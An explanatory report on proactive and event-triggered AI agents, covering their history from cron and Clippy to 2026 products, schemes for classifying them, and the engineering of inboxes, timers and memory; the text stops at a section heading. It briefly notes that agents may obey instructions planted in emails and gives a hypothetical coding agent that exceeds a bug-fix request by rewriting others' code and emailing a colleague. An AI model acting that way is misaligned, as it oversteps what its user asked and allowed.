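# Proactive and event-triggered AI agents: systems that act without a user prompt

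## What it means for an AI agent to act without being asked

A proactive AI agent is a software system that decides whether and when to act for its user. A related type, the event-triggered agent, starts work when something happens outside it, such as an email arriving or a piece of code changing. Both differ from a chatbot, which acts only in response to a user's message. Researchers and software companies have been trying to build such agents since well before language models existed. Versions built on language models reached the general public in 2025 and 2026.

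In this report, an agent is a software system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It chooses them using a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A tool is any ordinary program the model can call, for example to search a mailbox or send a message. A surrounding program sends the model a text containing its instructions, a description of what has just happened, and perhaps notes from earlier work. The model writes a request to use a tool. The surrounding program executes the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the surrounding program stops it.

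A run is one stretch of an agent's work, from when something starts it until it stops. The model does nothing between runs. Even an agent advertised as "always-on" is idle for most of the day, though it keeps its memory between runs and can start at any time. Each run therefore needs something to start it, called the trigger.

### The unsent invoice

Suppose an illustrator, Ines, delivered a set of drawings to a publisher three weeks ago and has forgotten the invoice, which is still a draft in her accounting program. Her assistant is an agent of the kind just described, with access to her mail, calendar and accounts.

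The simplest way for Ines to find the invoice is to ask the assistant whether she ever billed the publisher. Her message is then the trigger, and the assistant is behaving like a chatbot with tools. If she had instead told it in January to list, every Friday at four, all drafts more than a week old, the trigger would be a schedule. If she had told it to bring her the invoice whenever a client accepts a job, the trigger would be an outside event, in this case the publisher's message that the drawings have gone to print.

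Both of the January orders are standing instructions, which Ines gives once and which apply to many later runs. She decides in advance for a whole class of cases, including some she did not think of, such as a client who accepts the drawings but disputes the fee. But she is still the one who decided that invoices are worth watching.

In the last version, nobody has mentioned invoices. The assistant looks over her affairs, finds a finished job with no bill, and tells her. This is a proactive agent in the strict sense, because the trigger is the agent's own review of the situation. In practice, a clock or an event still has to start that review, since a model can't wake itself between runs. The difference is how much the model then has to decide, which is almost nothing if the instruction is "List the drafts older than a week" and nearly everything if it is "See whether anything needs attention."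 Many real instructions fall in between, and some, such as "keep my finances tidy," could reasonably be classified either way.

An assistant that acts without being asked can make two kinds of error. If Ines and the publisher have agreed to put the bill off until the new tax year, a reminder is a false alarm. The assistant misses an opportunity if it finds the draft, guesses that she has a reason for not sending it, and doesn't remind her before the publisher closes its books for the year. A designer can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Reducing both requires better information about Ines, and much of the early research was an attempt to obtain it.

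### Timers, rules and assistants that guess

Software that starts without a user present is almost as old as shared computers. Unix, an operating system from the 1970s, came with a small program called cron. Every minute, cron checks a table of times and commands and runs any commands that are due. Producing the Friday list of old drafts takes little more than cron.

Databases gained the other half, the ability to respond to events, in the 1980s. *The HiPAC Project* (Dayal and colleagues, 1988) based this on event-condition-action rules, in which the database checks a condition when an event occurs and carries out an action if the condition holds. In Ines's case, the event might be that someone marks a job as delivered, the condition that no sent invoice has the job's number, and the action a reminder. Such rules run fast, take little computation, and do the same thing every time. They can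 also trigger each other, since one rule's action may be another rule's event. *Behavior of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) gives ways to check in advance whether a set of rules must eventually stop.

The more serious limit is that somebody has to foresee all three parts, and the event has to show up in the data. If a publisher writes to Ines, "these are lovely, off to the printer!", the publisher has told her the job is done, but no field in her database has changed.

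*Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, describes agents that sorted email, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended music. Maes tried to remove the need for foresight by having the agents learn mainly from watching what their users did. The email agent stored the details of each situation, such as the sender and subject line, together with the user's action. When a new message arrived, it found the most similar past cases, predicted what the user would do, and computed a confidence level for that prediction. The user set two thresholds. Above the "do-it" threshold, the agent acted alone and kept a record for the user to inspect. Between the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds, it made a suggestion and waited. Below the "tell-me" threshold, it neither acted nor made a suggestion.

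Maes saw this slow apprenticeship as a way for the agent to earn the user's trust as much as to become competent, because a user who has watched it guess correctly for some weeks has reason to let it do more. The drawback is that the agent has learned little about situations it has rarely seen. Maes partly addressed this by letting a new agent consult other users' agents, which helps when those users have met the same situation and handle it in the same way.

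In *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (1997), the record of a public debate with Maes, the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman argued that people want software they can predict and control, and that they should feel responsible for what it does. Maes replied that agents would supplement direct-manipulation interfaces rather than replace them, and that people had too much to attend to by hand. It seems possible to accept both points, since an overloaded user may want help and still resent help that arrives unpredictably. Microsoft would soon offer this kind of help to a very large number of people.

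### Lumière and the paperclip

The Lumière project began at Microsoft Research in 1993. Its goal was a help system that would work out what a user was trying to do and whether the user would welcome help. The researchers started by having human experts do the system's job (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998, *The Lumière Project*). Volunteers who believed an experimental program was tracking them worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched their actions and typed advice.

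The experts could often identify a goal, but they were uncertain much of the time, and bad advice disrupted the volunteers' work. Volunteers took the advice seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. They would drop what they were doing to try the suggested feature, and the expert would take this as a sign that the guess was right and give more advice in the same wrong direction. A helper that judges its success by whether people respond can therefore mistake a wrong guess for a right one.

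The software that came out of this work used a Bayesian network, a model of probabilities that connects things a program cannot see, such as the user's goal and level of skill, with behavior it can see. Someone who wanders through the menus, pauses after a burst of activity, or undoes the last command is somewhat more likely to need help. The prototype kept a profile of the user's competence and offered help unasked only when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold the user could set. (Horvitz later turned the choice of when to step in into a general decision rule that weighs expected benefits against costs.)

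Microsoft shipped a descendant of this work in Office 97 as the Office Assistant, an animated character whose default form, a paperclip, became known as Clippy. According to the researchers, the product left out much of what they had built. It kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only a short stretch of recent actions. It used the Bayesian part mainly to interpret questions that users typed, and a separate, simpler set of rules determined when to offer unrequested tips.

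People intensely disliked Clippy, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010), by Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied social responses to computers, and Corina Yen, explains that the main complaint was that Clippy took no notice of the person using it. It offered help with writing a letter whenever a user typed "Dear" at the top of a page, no matter how many times the user had refused. It treated a secretary who had written thousands of letters as a beginner. It also moved about at the edge of the screen while people were trying to concentrate. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

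In the letter example, at least, the Assistant usually recognized what users were doing, because most people who type "Dear" are writing a letter. But it had no way to tell whether a particular person wanted help at that moment. Its rule ignored the record of past refusals, which would have been the easiest evidence to get.

Around 2000, engineers began using "proactive" in a second sense. David Tennenhouse, then head of research at Intel, pointed out in *Proactive Computing* (2000) that most new processors were going into cars, appliances and sensors rather than desktop machines. There were too many for people to attend to one at a time, and many had to respond faster than a person can. Tennenhouse concluded that people would have to move from inside the loop, where they approve each step, to above it, where they supervise. Maes and Horvitz wanted software to act unasked to spare users some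 effort, whereas Tennenhouse's machines act unasked because no user could keep up with them.

### What language models changed

All of these systems depended on work people had done beforehand. Somebody wrote the database rule, listed the signs of a confused spreadsheet user, or, for Maes's agents, supplied weeks of examples. Google Now, which put cards about traffic and flights on Android phones from 2012, was proactive in much the same way, since its engineers decided which kinds of card it could show.

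A language model can both interpret an event and carry out the response, without this preparation for each new case. Given the publisher's note, the contract and the job list, it can work out that the client has accepted the drawings, that the contract makes half the fee payable on acceptance, and that the draft invoice mistakenly asks for all of it. It can then correct the draft and write the covering email. The same system could deal with a canceled flight an hour later. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explained this change to newspaper readers with a similar case, in which an agent receives a coworker's message, works out what its user might want to reply, and sends the answer.

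Using a model instead of a database rule has drawbacks. A model is less predictable, because it may interpret the same note differently on two occasions. Because it can follow instructions in ordinary language, it may also follow instructions that a stranger has planted in an email. And even a model that reads well may still interrupt people who don't want to be interrupted, as the paperclip did. The publisher's note doesn't show whether Ines wants to hear about the invoice this afternoon.

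### Products up to December 2026

In January 2025 Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, popularized the phrase "ambient agents" for agents that respond to a stream of events instead of a chat message. OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse on September 25, 2025. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a nightly run that researches topics for the user and delivers the results the next day. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025 under another name, starts when it receives a chat message, on a schedule, or at a regular "heartbeat," when the model checks whether anything needs doing. Gizmodo credits it with setting off the craze for personal agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026) reported on Gemini Spark on May 19, 2026. Spark users set "recurring tasks or triggers," according to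 Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026).

Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it works on a goal the user shares, returns when something changes and makes suggestions unprompted. On September 29, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that take a goal from the user and continue working on it between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list two other additions from the same day: automations that start when something changes in a connected app, and Codex Security Cloud, a coding agent that scans software for security flaws on demand, on a schedule and whenever a programmer commits new code. Since October 28, dots have also been able to text their users first. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*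 that they "find ways to help before you ask."

Most of these makers use the word "proactive" for quite different divisions of labor between user and agent. Pulse picked its own topics, but many students who tried it early began to find it useful once they told it what they wanted to see. OpenAI later announced that it was replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks, for which the user writes the instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains the change by saying that proactive help had proved most useful when it was personal, led to action and let the user steer it.

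Dots leave more of the choice to the agent. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a demonstration in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. It orders nothing until the user approves. The user had not asked about food, so the dot is proactive in the strict sense. A company's demonstration cannot show how often the dot would make unneeded suggestions, such as offering dinner to someone who has already eaten.

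## Classifying an agent by what starts it and who chooses the work

Researchers have not settled what "proactive" means any more than the companies have. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a robotics paper, found roboticists using the word for machines that time an action precisely, start a conversation, offer extra information, ask questions, or act on a need they expect somebody to have. Anyone who has to approve or supervise an agent needs a description that doesn't depend on the word, and four questions will usually produce one:

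1. What starts a run? It may be a user's message, a schedule, an outside event or the agent's own review of the situation. The answer is the agent's mode of invocation.
2. Who decided that this work was worth doing? The more the agent decided it, and not a person, the more initiative the agent has.
3. Who supervises the run once it has begun? The less anyone does, the more autonomy the agent has.
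4. How long is the task? The usual measure is the time a skilled person would need for it.

A configuration file or log normally shows what starts a run. Many products have several kinds of trigger, so it is best to classify each kind of run separately. For an agent's own review, the log shows only the timer or event that started it, so classifying the run also requires reading the instruction that came with that trigger.

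We can tell who chose the work by comparing an action the agent took with the instructions people gave it. A person may have asked for that exact action, made a vague request that happens to cover it, or asked for nothing like it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of supervision, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval, and an observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

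Task length means how long the work would take a person, not how long the software stays switched on. An email agent may be on for a year and never do anything that would take a person more than a minute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose measuring the complexity of an agent's goals in a similar way, by comparing the length of the plans it can carry out with what people need for the same tasks.

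The questions work for any software, including some that has no language model in it. Here are the answers for eight systems:

| System | What starts a run | Who chose the work | Supervision of the run | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | An email arrives | The user or mail provider, in advance | None, though the user can check the junk folder | Seconds |
| Office Assistant in Office 97 | The user does something, such as typing "Dear" | The software, from tips Microsoft had prepared | The user accepts or refuses each offer | Minutes at most |
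| Waymo driverless car | A passenger orders a ride | The passenger | Remote staff help in unusual situations | One trip |
| Auto-GPT, an open-source agent, in continuous mode | The user types in a goal | The user, though the agent picks the subtasks | None | Varies with the goal |
| Coding agent with a large feature to build | A developer's prompt | The developer | The developer reviews the finished code | A day or more |
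| Cursor Automations, jobs for a coding agent | A schedule or an event | The developer who set up the job | The developer reviews the result | Varies with the job |
| ChatGPT Pulse | A nightly schedule | Mostly the agent, with guidance from the user | None overnight; the user reads the results | A short research job |
| OpenAI's dot, in the dinner demonstration | The agent's own review | The agent | The user approves the order | Minutes |

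The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answer to another. An event starts the spam filter and a person starts the day-long coding job, which takes thousands of times longer, but both involve very little initiative. Pulse and a Friday list of old drafts both run on a schedule, but Pulse also has to choose its subject. The Office Assistant chose when to offer help but needed the user's agreement to do anything more. A Waymo car drives through a city by itself but doesn't choose its destination.

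In practice, the answers tend to go together. Usually nobody is watching a run that starts at three in the morning, and few people will approve each step of a task that takes a day. But a designer can change one answer and leave the others alone, for example by making the night-time run save its work as a draft, or by moving the Friday list from a timer to a button. Which answer the designer changes matters because each carries different risks. An agent that a stranger's email can start needs protection from strangers, even if its work is routine. An agent with a lot of initiative will raise false alarms, even if it can only send messages.

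### How researchers have drawn the line

*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) distinguished initiative from autonomy, listing autonomy, social ability, reactivity and "pro-activeness" as separate properties of an agent. An autonomous agent operates without people directly intervening and has some control over its own actions. A reactive agent notices changes around it and responds in good time. Besides responding, a pro-active agent shows "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative."

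These definitions don't fully match present usage. An agent that answers an email the moment it arrives is reactive in the 1995 sense, and Wooldridge and Jennings consider that a strength. Today "reactive" usually means that an agent waits for a user's prompt, so the same agent would count as more than reactive.

"Goal-directed" is also ambiguous, because an agent can pursue a goal persistently without having chosen it. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) calls it "planning-based proactivity" when coding agents diagnose a bug, search a repository and write a patch. These agents do plan, but if a developer reported the bug and assigned it to the agent, the developer decided that it was worth fixing.

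Händler (2023), in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, distinguishes automation, in which software carries out tasks without human input, from autonomy, in which software makes the decisions about tasks. Händler rated seven systems of cooperating language-model agents on twelve aspects of their design. A score of 0 means the designers' fixed rules decide that aspect, and a 2 means the agents organize it themselves. Auto-GPT scored 2 for breaking a goal into tasks and 0 for distributing them. Zapier, a workflow tool that Händler included for contrast, scored 0 on eleven of the twelve because its users write out the steps.

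All seven agent systems start from a goal that a user types in. They can therefore reach the top of Händler's scale while having no initiative in the sense of the second question, and Händler acknowledges that the levels leave out "proactive agency." The levels measure autonomy as independence from the rules a system's architects wrote, so a system at the highest level may still constantly ask its user for decisions.

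### Three levels, and where coding agents fall

A later paper, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), sorts agents that write software into three levels of proactivity. A Level 1 agent is reactive and runs only when a developer prompts it. A Level 2 agent is scheduled, which in this paper means that it runs at set times or in response to predefined events. It may filter or rank what it finds, but it doesn't learn when a particular developer wants to hear from it. A Level 3 agent is "situation-aware." It follows a continuous stream of events from several sources and chooses whether to notify the developer, ask a question, draft something or stay silent. It chooses by weighing the expected benefit of interrupting against the disruption to the developer, and it adjusts to how the developer responds.

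They illustrate Level 3 with a payment provider that announces it will retire an old version of its interface in two weeks. At first the only sign is a release note, the tests all pass, and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident, so the agent should say nothing. It should speak up later, when the developer starts work on the checkout code, the tests begin to show warnings, and the team agrees in a chat thread to migrate that week. If the developer then hands over routine migration work, the agent can draft the change. The release note is the same throughout, and a rule that fires on release notes would have sent its message on the first day, when the agent should have stayed silent.

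Bui and Evangelopoulos then compared five deployed coding agents, going by public documents. They looked for evidence that each product

- works out the cost of interrupting,
- treats silence as a possible action,
- learns from the individual developer's feedback,
- draws on at least three kinds of source, such as code, project plans and team messages, and
- can reach developers who haven't opened a separate tool.

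Bui and Evangelopoulos rated Cursor Background Agents at Level 1, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines at Level 2. All five could reach the developer, but Bui and Evangelopoulos found no documentation that any of them estimates how disruptive an interruption would be or deliberately stays silent. Of the five, only Cursor Automations clearly drew on enough kinds of source. It also got partial credit for learning because it has a memory, though it was unclear whether the memory affects what it shows. The only Level 3 entry was LangChain's ambient agents, a reference design rather than a deployed product. It got only partial credit for estimating how disruptive an interruption would be, which is part of the definition of Level 3.

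Missing documentation is fairly weak evidence that a feature is missing. A company could tell its agent not to bother the developer with trifles in an unpublished instruction, and the comparison would miss it. The comparison also dates from May 2026, and several products in this field are newer. Still, the result fits what the makers mainly advertised, a longer list of triggers. Google announced new Jules features under the headline "New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner," and Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, put Jules at the middle level.

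The levels have a drawback as a classification because Level 3 requires several things at once. Suppose an agent starts every night, reads everything its user has written, chooses its own projects, and reports on all of them the next morning regardless of what the user did with the last batch. This agent has a great deal of initiative, but the scale puts it at Level 2, along with a script that backs up a disk, because a clock starts it and it does not learn from the user's response. Level 3 describes an agent that uses its initiative well, and the scale has no level for one that uses it badly. The scale is therefore a good list of requirements for a builder, but someone who has to approve an agent also needs to recognize the bad kind.

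*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes proactive help along five separate dimensions, including the activation trigger, which can be a user's ongoing request, an external event or the agent's own review. It treats the trigger separately from how far the agent goes unasked (preparing material, suggesting or executing) and from whether the help belongs to the user's current task. The trigger is what prompts the agent to look for useful work, which is not always what starts the run, so a "user-triggered" agent can still come up with something its user never mentioned. Schedules have no category of their own, presumably because an agent that runs a fixed job on a timer doesn't need to look for work.

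### Is a trigger only a delayed prompt?

A skeptic could reject the whole subject because a model can't start itself, so someone must set up whatever starts it. The illustrator Ines wrote the instruction to list her drafts on Fridays, OpenAI's engineers decided that Pulse would run at night, and whoever installs OpenClaw accepts its regular heartbeat. On this view, an agent that "acts without being asked" is responding to an earlier request, and its trigger is a delayed prompt.

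*Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), doesn't count a timer set by the user as proactive. The timer goes off without a new prompt, but the user's rule fixes exactly when. The survey defines proactivity relative to an instruction, which can be a current request or a rule from long ago. To be proactive, the agent must introduce something the instruction doesn't already imply, such as an opportunity to help, a time to act, a subgoal or a step that changes something outside the agent. It must also have had an alternative, such as staying silent, and have chosen based on what it believes about the user's aims and the likely consequences. Finally, it must aim for a benefit that the user would endorse or share.

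This suggests answering the skeptic case by case, by asking how specific the standing instruction was and whether its author could have predicted the run.

Ines might give an agent three kinds of order. The first, "Every Friday at four, list the drafts more than a week old," is completely specific, so Ines could write the list herself from her accounts as they stood that Friday. With the second, "bring me the invoice whenever a client accepts a job," she could predict the kind of action but might disagree about a case, for instance if the agent treated a publisher's polite "these are lovely" as an acceptance. With the third, "keep my finances tidy," she could read all the mail and accounts the agent had read and still not guess that it would spend the run comparing insurance premiums. Ines gave all three orders, but the agent decided to look into insurance.

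Phone-based health programs fall in the middle. Their designers set the moments when the program may prompt someone and the options it can choose from, and the program decides at each moment whether to intervene. Tang and colleagues count these programs as proactive when that decision depends on the person's situation. The designer may know every possible message without knowing whether the program will send one at a given moment.

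For the prediction test to work, Ines has to know what the agent knew, or else any surprising email will make the agent seem to show initiative. She also has to predict what work the agent takes on, not how it does the work. Nobody can predict the exact patch a coding agent will write for a bug, but that doesn't show initiative. Tang and colleagues likewise exclude choices of wording, search path and implementation when the user has already requested the content. They also require that the agent choose in light of its beliefs, which is a good condition because a broken agent is unpredictable too.

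Another problem is that users learn to predict what an agent will do. After six months, Ines may know that "keep my finances tidy" produces an insurance comparison every January, although neither the instruction nor the agent has changed. It is therefore safer to treat a user's failed predictions as evidence that the instruction left a lot open than to define initiative by them.

Even if there is a person behind every trigger, as the skeptic argues, that doesn't show how much the agent decided. An immediate prompt can leave as much open as an old one. If a user says "Do something useful about my taxes while I'm at lunch," the agent starts right away but still has to choose the work. This is a reason to consider triggers and initiative separately, and the skeptic can accept it.

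After a trigger fires, an agent must still decide whether to act at all, when, and in what form. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the "activation problem". In Ferreira's example, a personal agent receives three things within a short interval: an urgent warning from a system at the user's work, a string of family messages about something happening at school, and a health alert because the user has been sitting still for hours. The agent should raise the warning first, hold the health alert until a pause, and summarize the messages later. If the messages said one of the children was hurt and on the way to the hospital, they would come first, and the agent might pass the warning on to a colleague.

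The user set up the monitoring in both versions, but that doesn't determine the order. Ferreira's paper makes a good case that the agent has a decision to make here. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well any existing agent makes that decision.

Whether an agent acts without instruction also depends on whose instruction is meant. When the Office Assistant offered to help with a letter, the user had not asked for help, but a Microsoft programmer had written the rule and could have predicted the offer exactly. The letter tip looks like preset automation by Tang and colleagues' definition, but to the user it interrupted, the Assistant showed plenty of initiative. Both descriptions seem fair, and the difference is useful in practice because it shows who could have prevented the interruption. The Lumière prototype, which estimated whether each user wanted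 help, would count as proactive by either standard.

The skeptic is right about responsibility. Ines wrote the vague instruction and left it running. If the agent cancels her insurance policy, she can truthfully tell the insurer that she never asked for that, but it probably won't help her much.

### Whether initiative is the top end of autonomy

Initiative and supervision are also separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. An assistant that does its assigned work alone needs less from the user than one that checks in at every step, and an assistant that also finds the work needs less still, so initiative can look like the highest level of autonomy. Some agent theorists have even defined autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and scales, includes levels of autonomy from Morris and colleagues (2023) that mix the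 two ideas. At their second level, the AI takes on a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human," and the description of the third level has no such restriction.

An agent with a lot of initiative doesn't always have a lot of autonomy. The Office Assistant and the dot that proposes dinner have a lot of initiative, but neither can finish anything until the user agrees. Other systems have high autonomy and hardly any initiative. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car 4 out of 5 for autonomy, the highest score of the four systems they profile, but the passenger still chooses its destination.

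The scale by Feng and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because its running example keeps the request, model and tools the same at all five levels. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user plans while the agent watches. The agent may suggest unrequested search queries, but it acts on a suggestion only after the user approves. At Level 5, the agent plans the research, downloads data, writes the analysis and delivers a report, and the user can only intervene by shutting it off. The unrequested suggestions therefore appear at the lowest level of autonomy, and even the Level 5 agent is doing the job the user gave it.

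The scale therefore also doesn't account for whether an agent starts work unprompted. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which assumes that someone issued one. Their Level 3 agent "takes initiative in task planning and execution," but only in deciding how to do a job the user has already chosen. An agent that finds Ines's forgotten invoice on its own would have no user under their definition, unless the person who switched it on counts as one.

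Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave slightly more room for initiative. They rate agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Initiative appears only at the highest level of goal complexity, where an agent can generate its own goals without limit and handle everything at the lower levels, including plans with many difficult subgoals. The scale has no level for an agent that gives itself only small jobs, such as reminding someone about a bill.

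They also sometimes mention who starts the work when they explain their autonomy scores. They say that ChatGPT-3.5, which gets a 2, needs a person to initiate tasks, and that people start and end the games of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which gets a 3. A Waymo car also needs a passenger's order, but they don't mention this when they give it a 4.

These gaps matter when organizations use the scales to decide how closely to examine an agent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It describes a Level 1 agent as one that "acts on command," which leaves out the unrequested suggestions that Feng and colleagues allow at this level. A reviewer who went by the autonomy level alone could put an assistant that interrupts people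 forty times a day in the lowest-risk category.

The merged view is partly right, because initiative involves some unsupervised activity even when the agent only makes a suggestion. An agent has to gather information before it can suggest anything, and usually nobody approves that step. The dot, for example, has already checked the calendar by the time it proposes dinner. An agent that both chooses its own work and carries it out alone is also more worrying than an agent that does only one of the two, because no person has considered the plan at any stage. Recording the two traits separately makes it easier to find agents that have both.

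### Extra work inside a requested task

An agent can show initiative in a run it didn't start. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), which compares a voice agent with sighted people who help remotely, uses a definition of proactivity that covers taking initiative at any point in an interaction as well as starting one.

Oh and colleagues also distinguish help with the user's current task from help with a separate one. In their example, a researcher spends the evening running the main experiments for a paper. The agent detects that the paper still lacks an executive summary and some ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes). It waits until the researcher has stopped for the night and the processors are free, then runs the ablations and drafts the summary. The ablations arguably belong to the researcher's current task. The summary is closer to a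 new task, though it could reasonably be classified either way.

It can be hard to tell extra work from necessary work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program displays dates. The agent fixes the bug, updates a software library, rewrites an untidy function in a neighboring file, and emails the colleague who wrote that function. If the bug couldn't be fixed without updating the library, the request implied the update. One workable test is whether the developer would still have what they asked for if the extra step were undone. If the dates display correctly with the old library, the agent chose the update itself. Either way, it chose to rewrite the function and send the email.

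Tang and colleagues count a clarifying question as proactive when the answer changes what the agent does next and no fixed procedure required the agent to ask. If a developer writes "clean up the dates" and the agent asks which format to use when it could have guessed, it has taken a small amount of initiative. The question doesn't change who requested the work. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a chatbot consults a medical agent, which then asks follow-up questions. The chatbot remains the user because it made the original request.

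One should therefore ask who chose the work for each substantial thing an agent does, not just once per run. In the date example, the developer chose the bug fix, and the agent chose to rewrite the function and send the email. A company whose agent runs only when an employee types something also can't assume that the agent will do only what employees ask. The agent emailed the colleague during a run that the developer had started by hand.

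## Building an agent that starts on events and schedules

Because a model can't start itself, building an agent that runs unprompted mostly means building the program around the model. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the cycle this program must run. When an event arrives, the program opens a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls the model works from. The model uses its tools until it finishes. The program then saves what later runs will need, and everything stops until the next event.

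*Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes a small platform whose assistants run for a few minutes a day. They use small virtual machines that the cloud provider suspends after each run. The provider keeps a snapshot of the disk, and the next message restores the machine as it was. Baeke rejected two simpler designs. Keeping a separate computing environment running for each assistant would mean paying around the clock for something that is idle 99% of the time. Creating a fresh environment for every request and then deleting it would also delete any installed tool or half-finished spreadsheet.

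Cloudflare, which hosts agents, describes them in its *Long-running agents* documentation as "durable identities, not always-on processes." On its platform, stored data and schedules survive a shutdown, but a timer held only in memory does not. An afternoon of testing may not reveal this difference, because nothing shuts the agent down in that time.

### The five parts around the model

Anthropic's guide divides the surrounding program into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

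The inbox is a list of events, usually in a database. A small handler writes each new event to the list, and a separate worker reads the list and starts the agent runs. Without an inbox, each event source has to call the agent directly. Two events that arrive together can then start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event.

Timers let an agent act when no outside event triggers it. If the illustrator Ines sends her invoice and the publisher doesn't pay within thirty days, nobody sends a message about it, so an agent that only responds to messages would never chase the payment.

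Memory carries information from one session to the next. Suppose the agent asks Ines about the unsent invoice and she replies that the publisher wants it in the new tax year. Without memory, the agent finds the same draft on its next run and asks her again. Sending the model every old transcript would eventually exceed the amount of text it can read at once. Anthropic's hosted service for agents stores the full session record separately and lets the agent retrieve parts of it.

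Permissions define in advance what the agent may do when nobody is available to ask. Without them, an unattended run either stops at the first doubtful step or continues with whatever access it has.

The outbox has to deliver the agent's results to people and handle its questions. Without one, results can sit in a transcript that nobody opens. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a recorded talk, Harrison Chase presents LangChain's prototype "agent inbox," which is an outbox in Anthropic's terms. It lists actions that need approval, and a person can approve or edit them, or answer the agent's questions. LangChain's software saves the agent's whole state when it pauses, so the person can take a second or a day to reply.

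### One invoice through the inbox

Ines's publisher writes "these are lovely, off to the printer!", and her mail provider notifies the agent. The provider receives no confirmation in time, so it sends the notification again. The handler finds the notification's unique identifier already on the list and discards the copy. This catches only exact repeats. If an editor and an art director both write that the drawings have gone to print, the agent receives two different events about one acceptance. It must then check its memory or the invoice to see whether the bill has gone out.

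As the worker starts on the publisher's email, a second email arrives asking Ines to put an order number on the invoice. If both emails started runs immediately, one run could send the invoice while the other was still adding the number. The worker therefore marks the first email as in progress and leaves the second waiting. This keeps the runs from overlapping, but the invoice still goes out without its number and the next run has to correct it. The worker could avoid this by waiting a minute before starting a run, then giving the model all of Ines's new events together.

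If the computer fails in the middle of the run, the note stays marked as in progress, so the worker needs a rule that returns an event to the waiting list after, say, ten minutes. But restarting the run from the beginning could bill the publisher twice. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) explains how to resume the run by recording the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the top but skips every step with a recorded result. If the recorded results include the model's replies, the new attempt also follows the original plan, whereas a model asked again might choose a different one.

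The computer can still fail after the email goes out but before the program records it, and the program would then send the email again. Some services accept an identifier with each request and reject repeats. For an ordinary mailbox, it is easier to have the agent check the sent folder before sending.

### What each kind of trigger costs and misses

Builders can start an agent with a webhook, which is a message that one program sends to another when something happens. They can also use a schedule, a periodic self-check (such as OpenClaw's heartbeat), or continuous sensing of a screen, microphone or room.

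| Trigger | Delay | Cost when nothing has happened | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webhook | Usually seconds | Almost none | Anything the sending service doesn't report, such as a payment that never comes |
| Schedule | Up to the full interval | One run each time | Anything that can't wait for the next run, or that the fixed job doesn't cover |
| Periodic self-check | Up to the full interval, and half of it on average | One review each time | Brief events between checks, and anything the model wrongly dismisses |
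| Continuous sensing | Usually seconds | Processing all day | Anything outside the sensor's range |

OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* recommends an exact schedule for a report due at nine sharp or a reminder in twenty minutes. It recommends a self-check for watching an inbox or calendar, because the agent can cover several things in one review and take the user's situation into account.

Self-checks can be expensive because companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. An agent that checks every 30 minutes makes 48 checks a day. At 20,000 tokens each, those checks use 960,000 tokens a day before the agent does any useful work. Webhooks aren't always cheaper, because an agent that uses 20,000 tokens on every incoming email will exceed that total on any day with more than 48 emails.

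Continuous sensing can use far more tokens. One screenshot every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens each, would use 8.64 million tokens a day. A builder would normally want a small program on the device to choose which moments to send to the model. Ordinary code can save tokens with the other triggers too. In Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide to the Hermes agent, a script fetches a web page and compares it with the previous version, so the model only has to judge whether the change matters.

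### OpenClaw's periodic check

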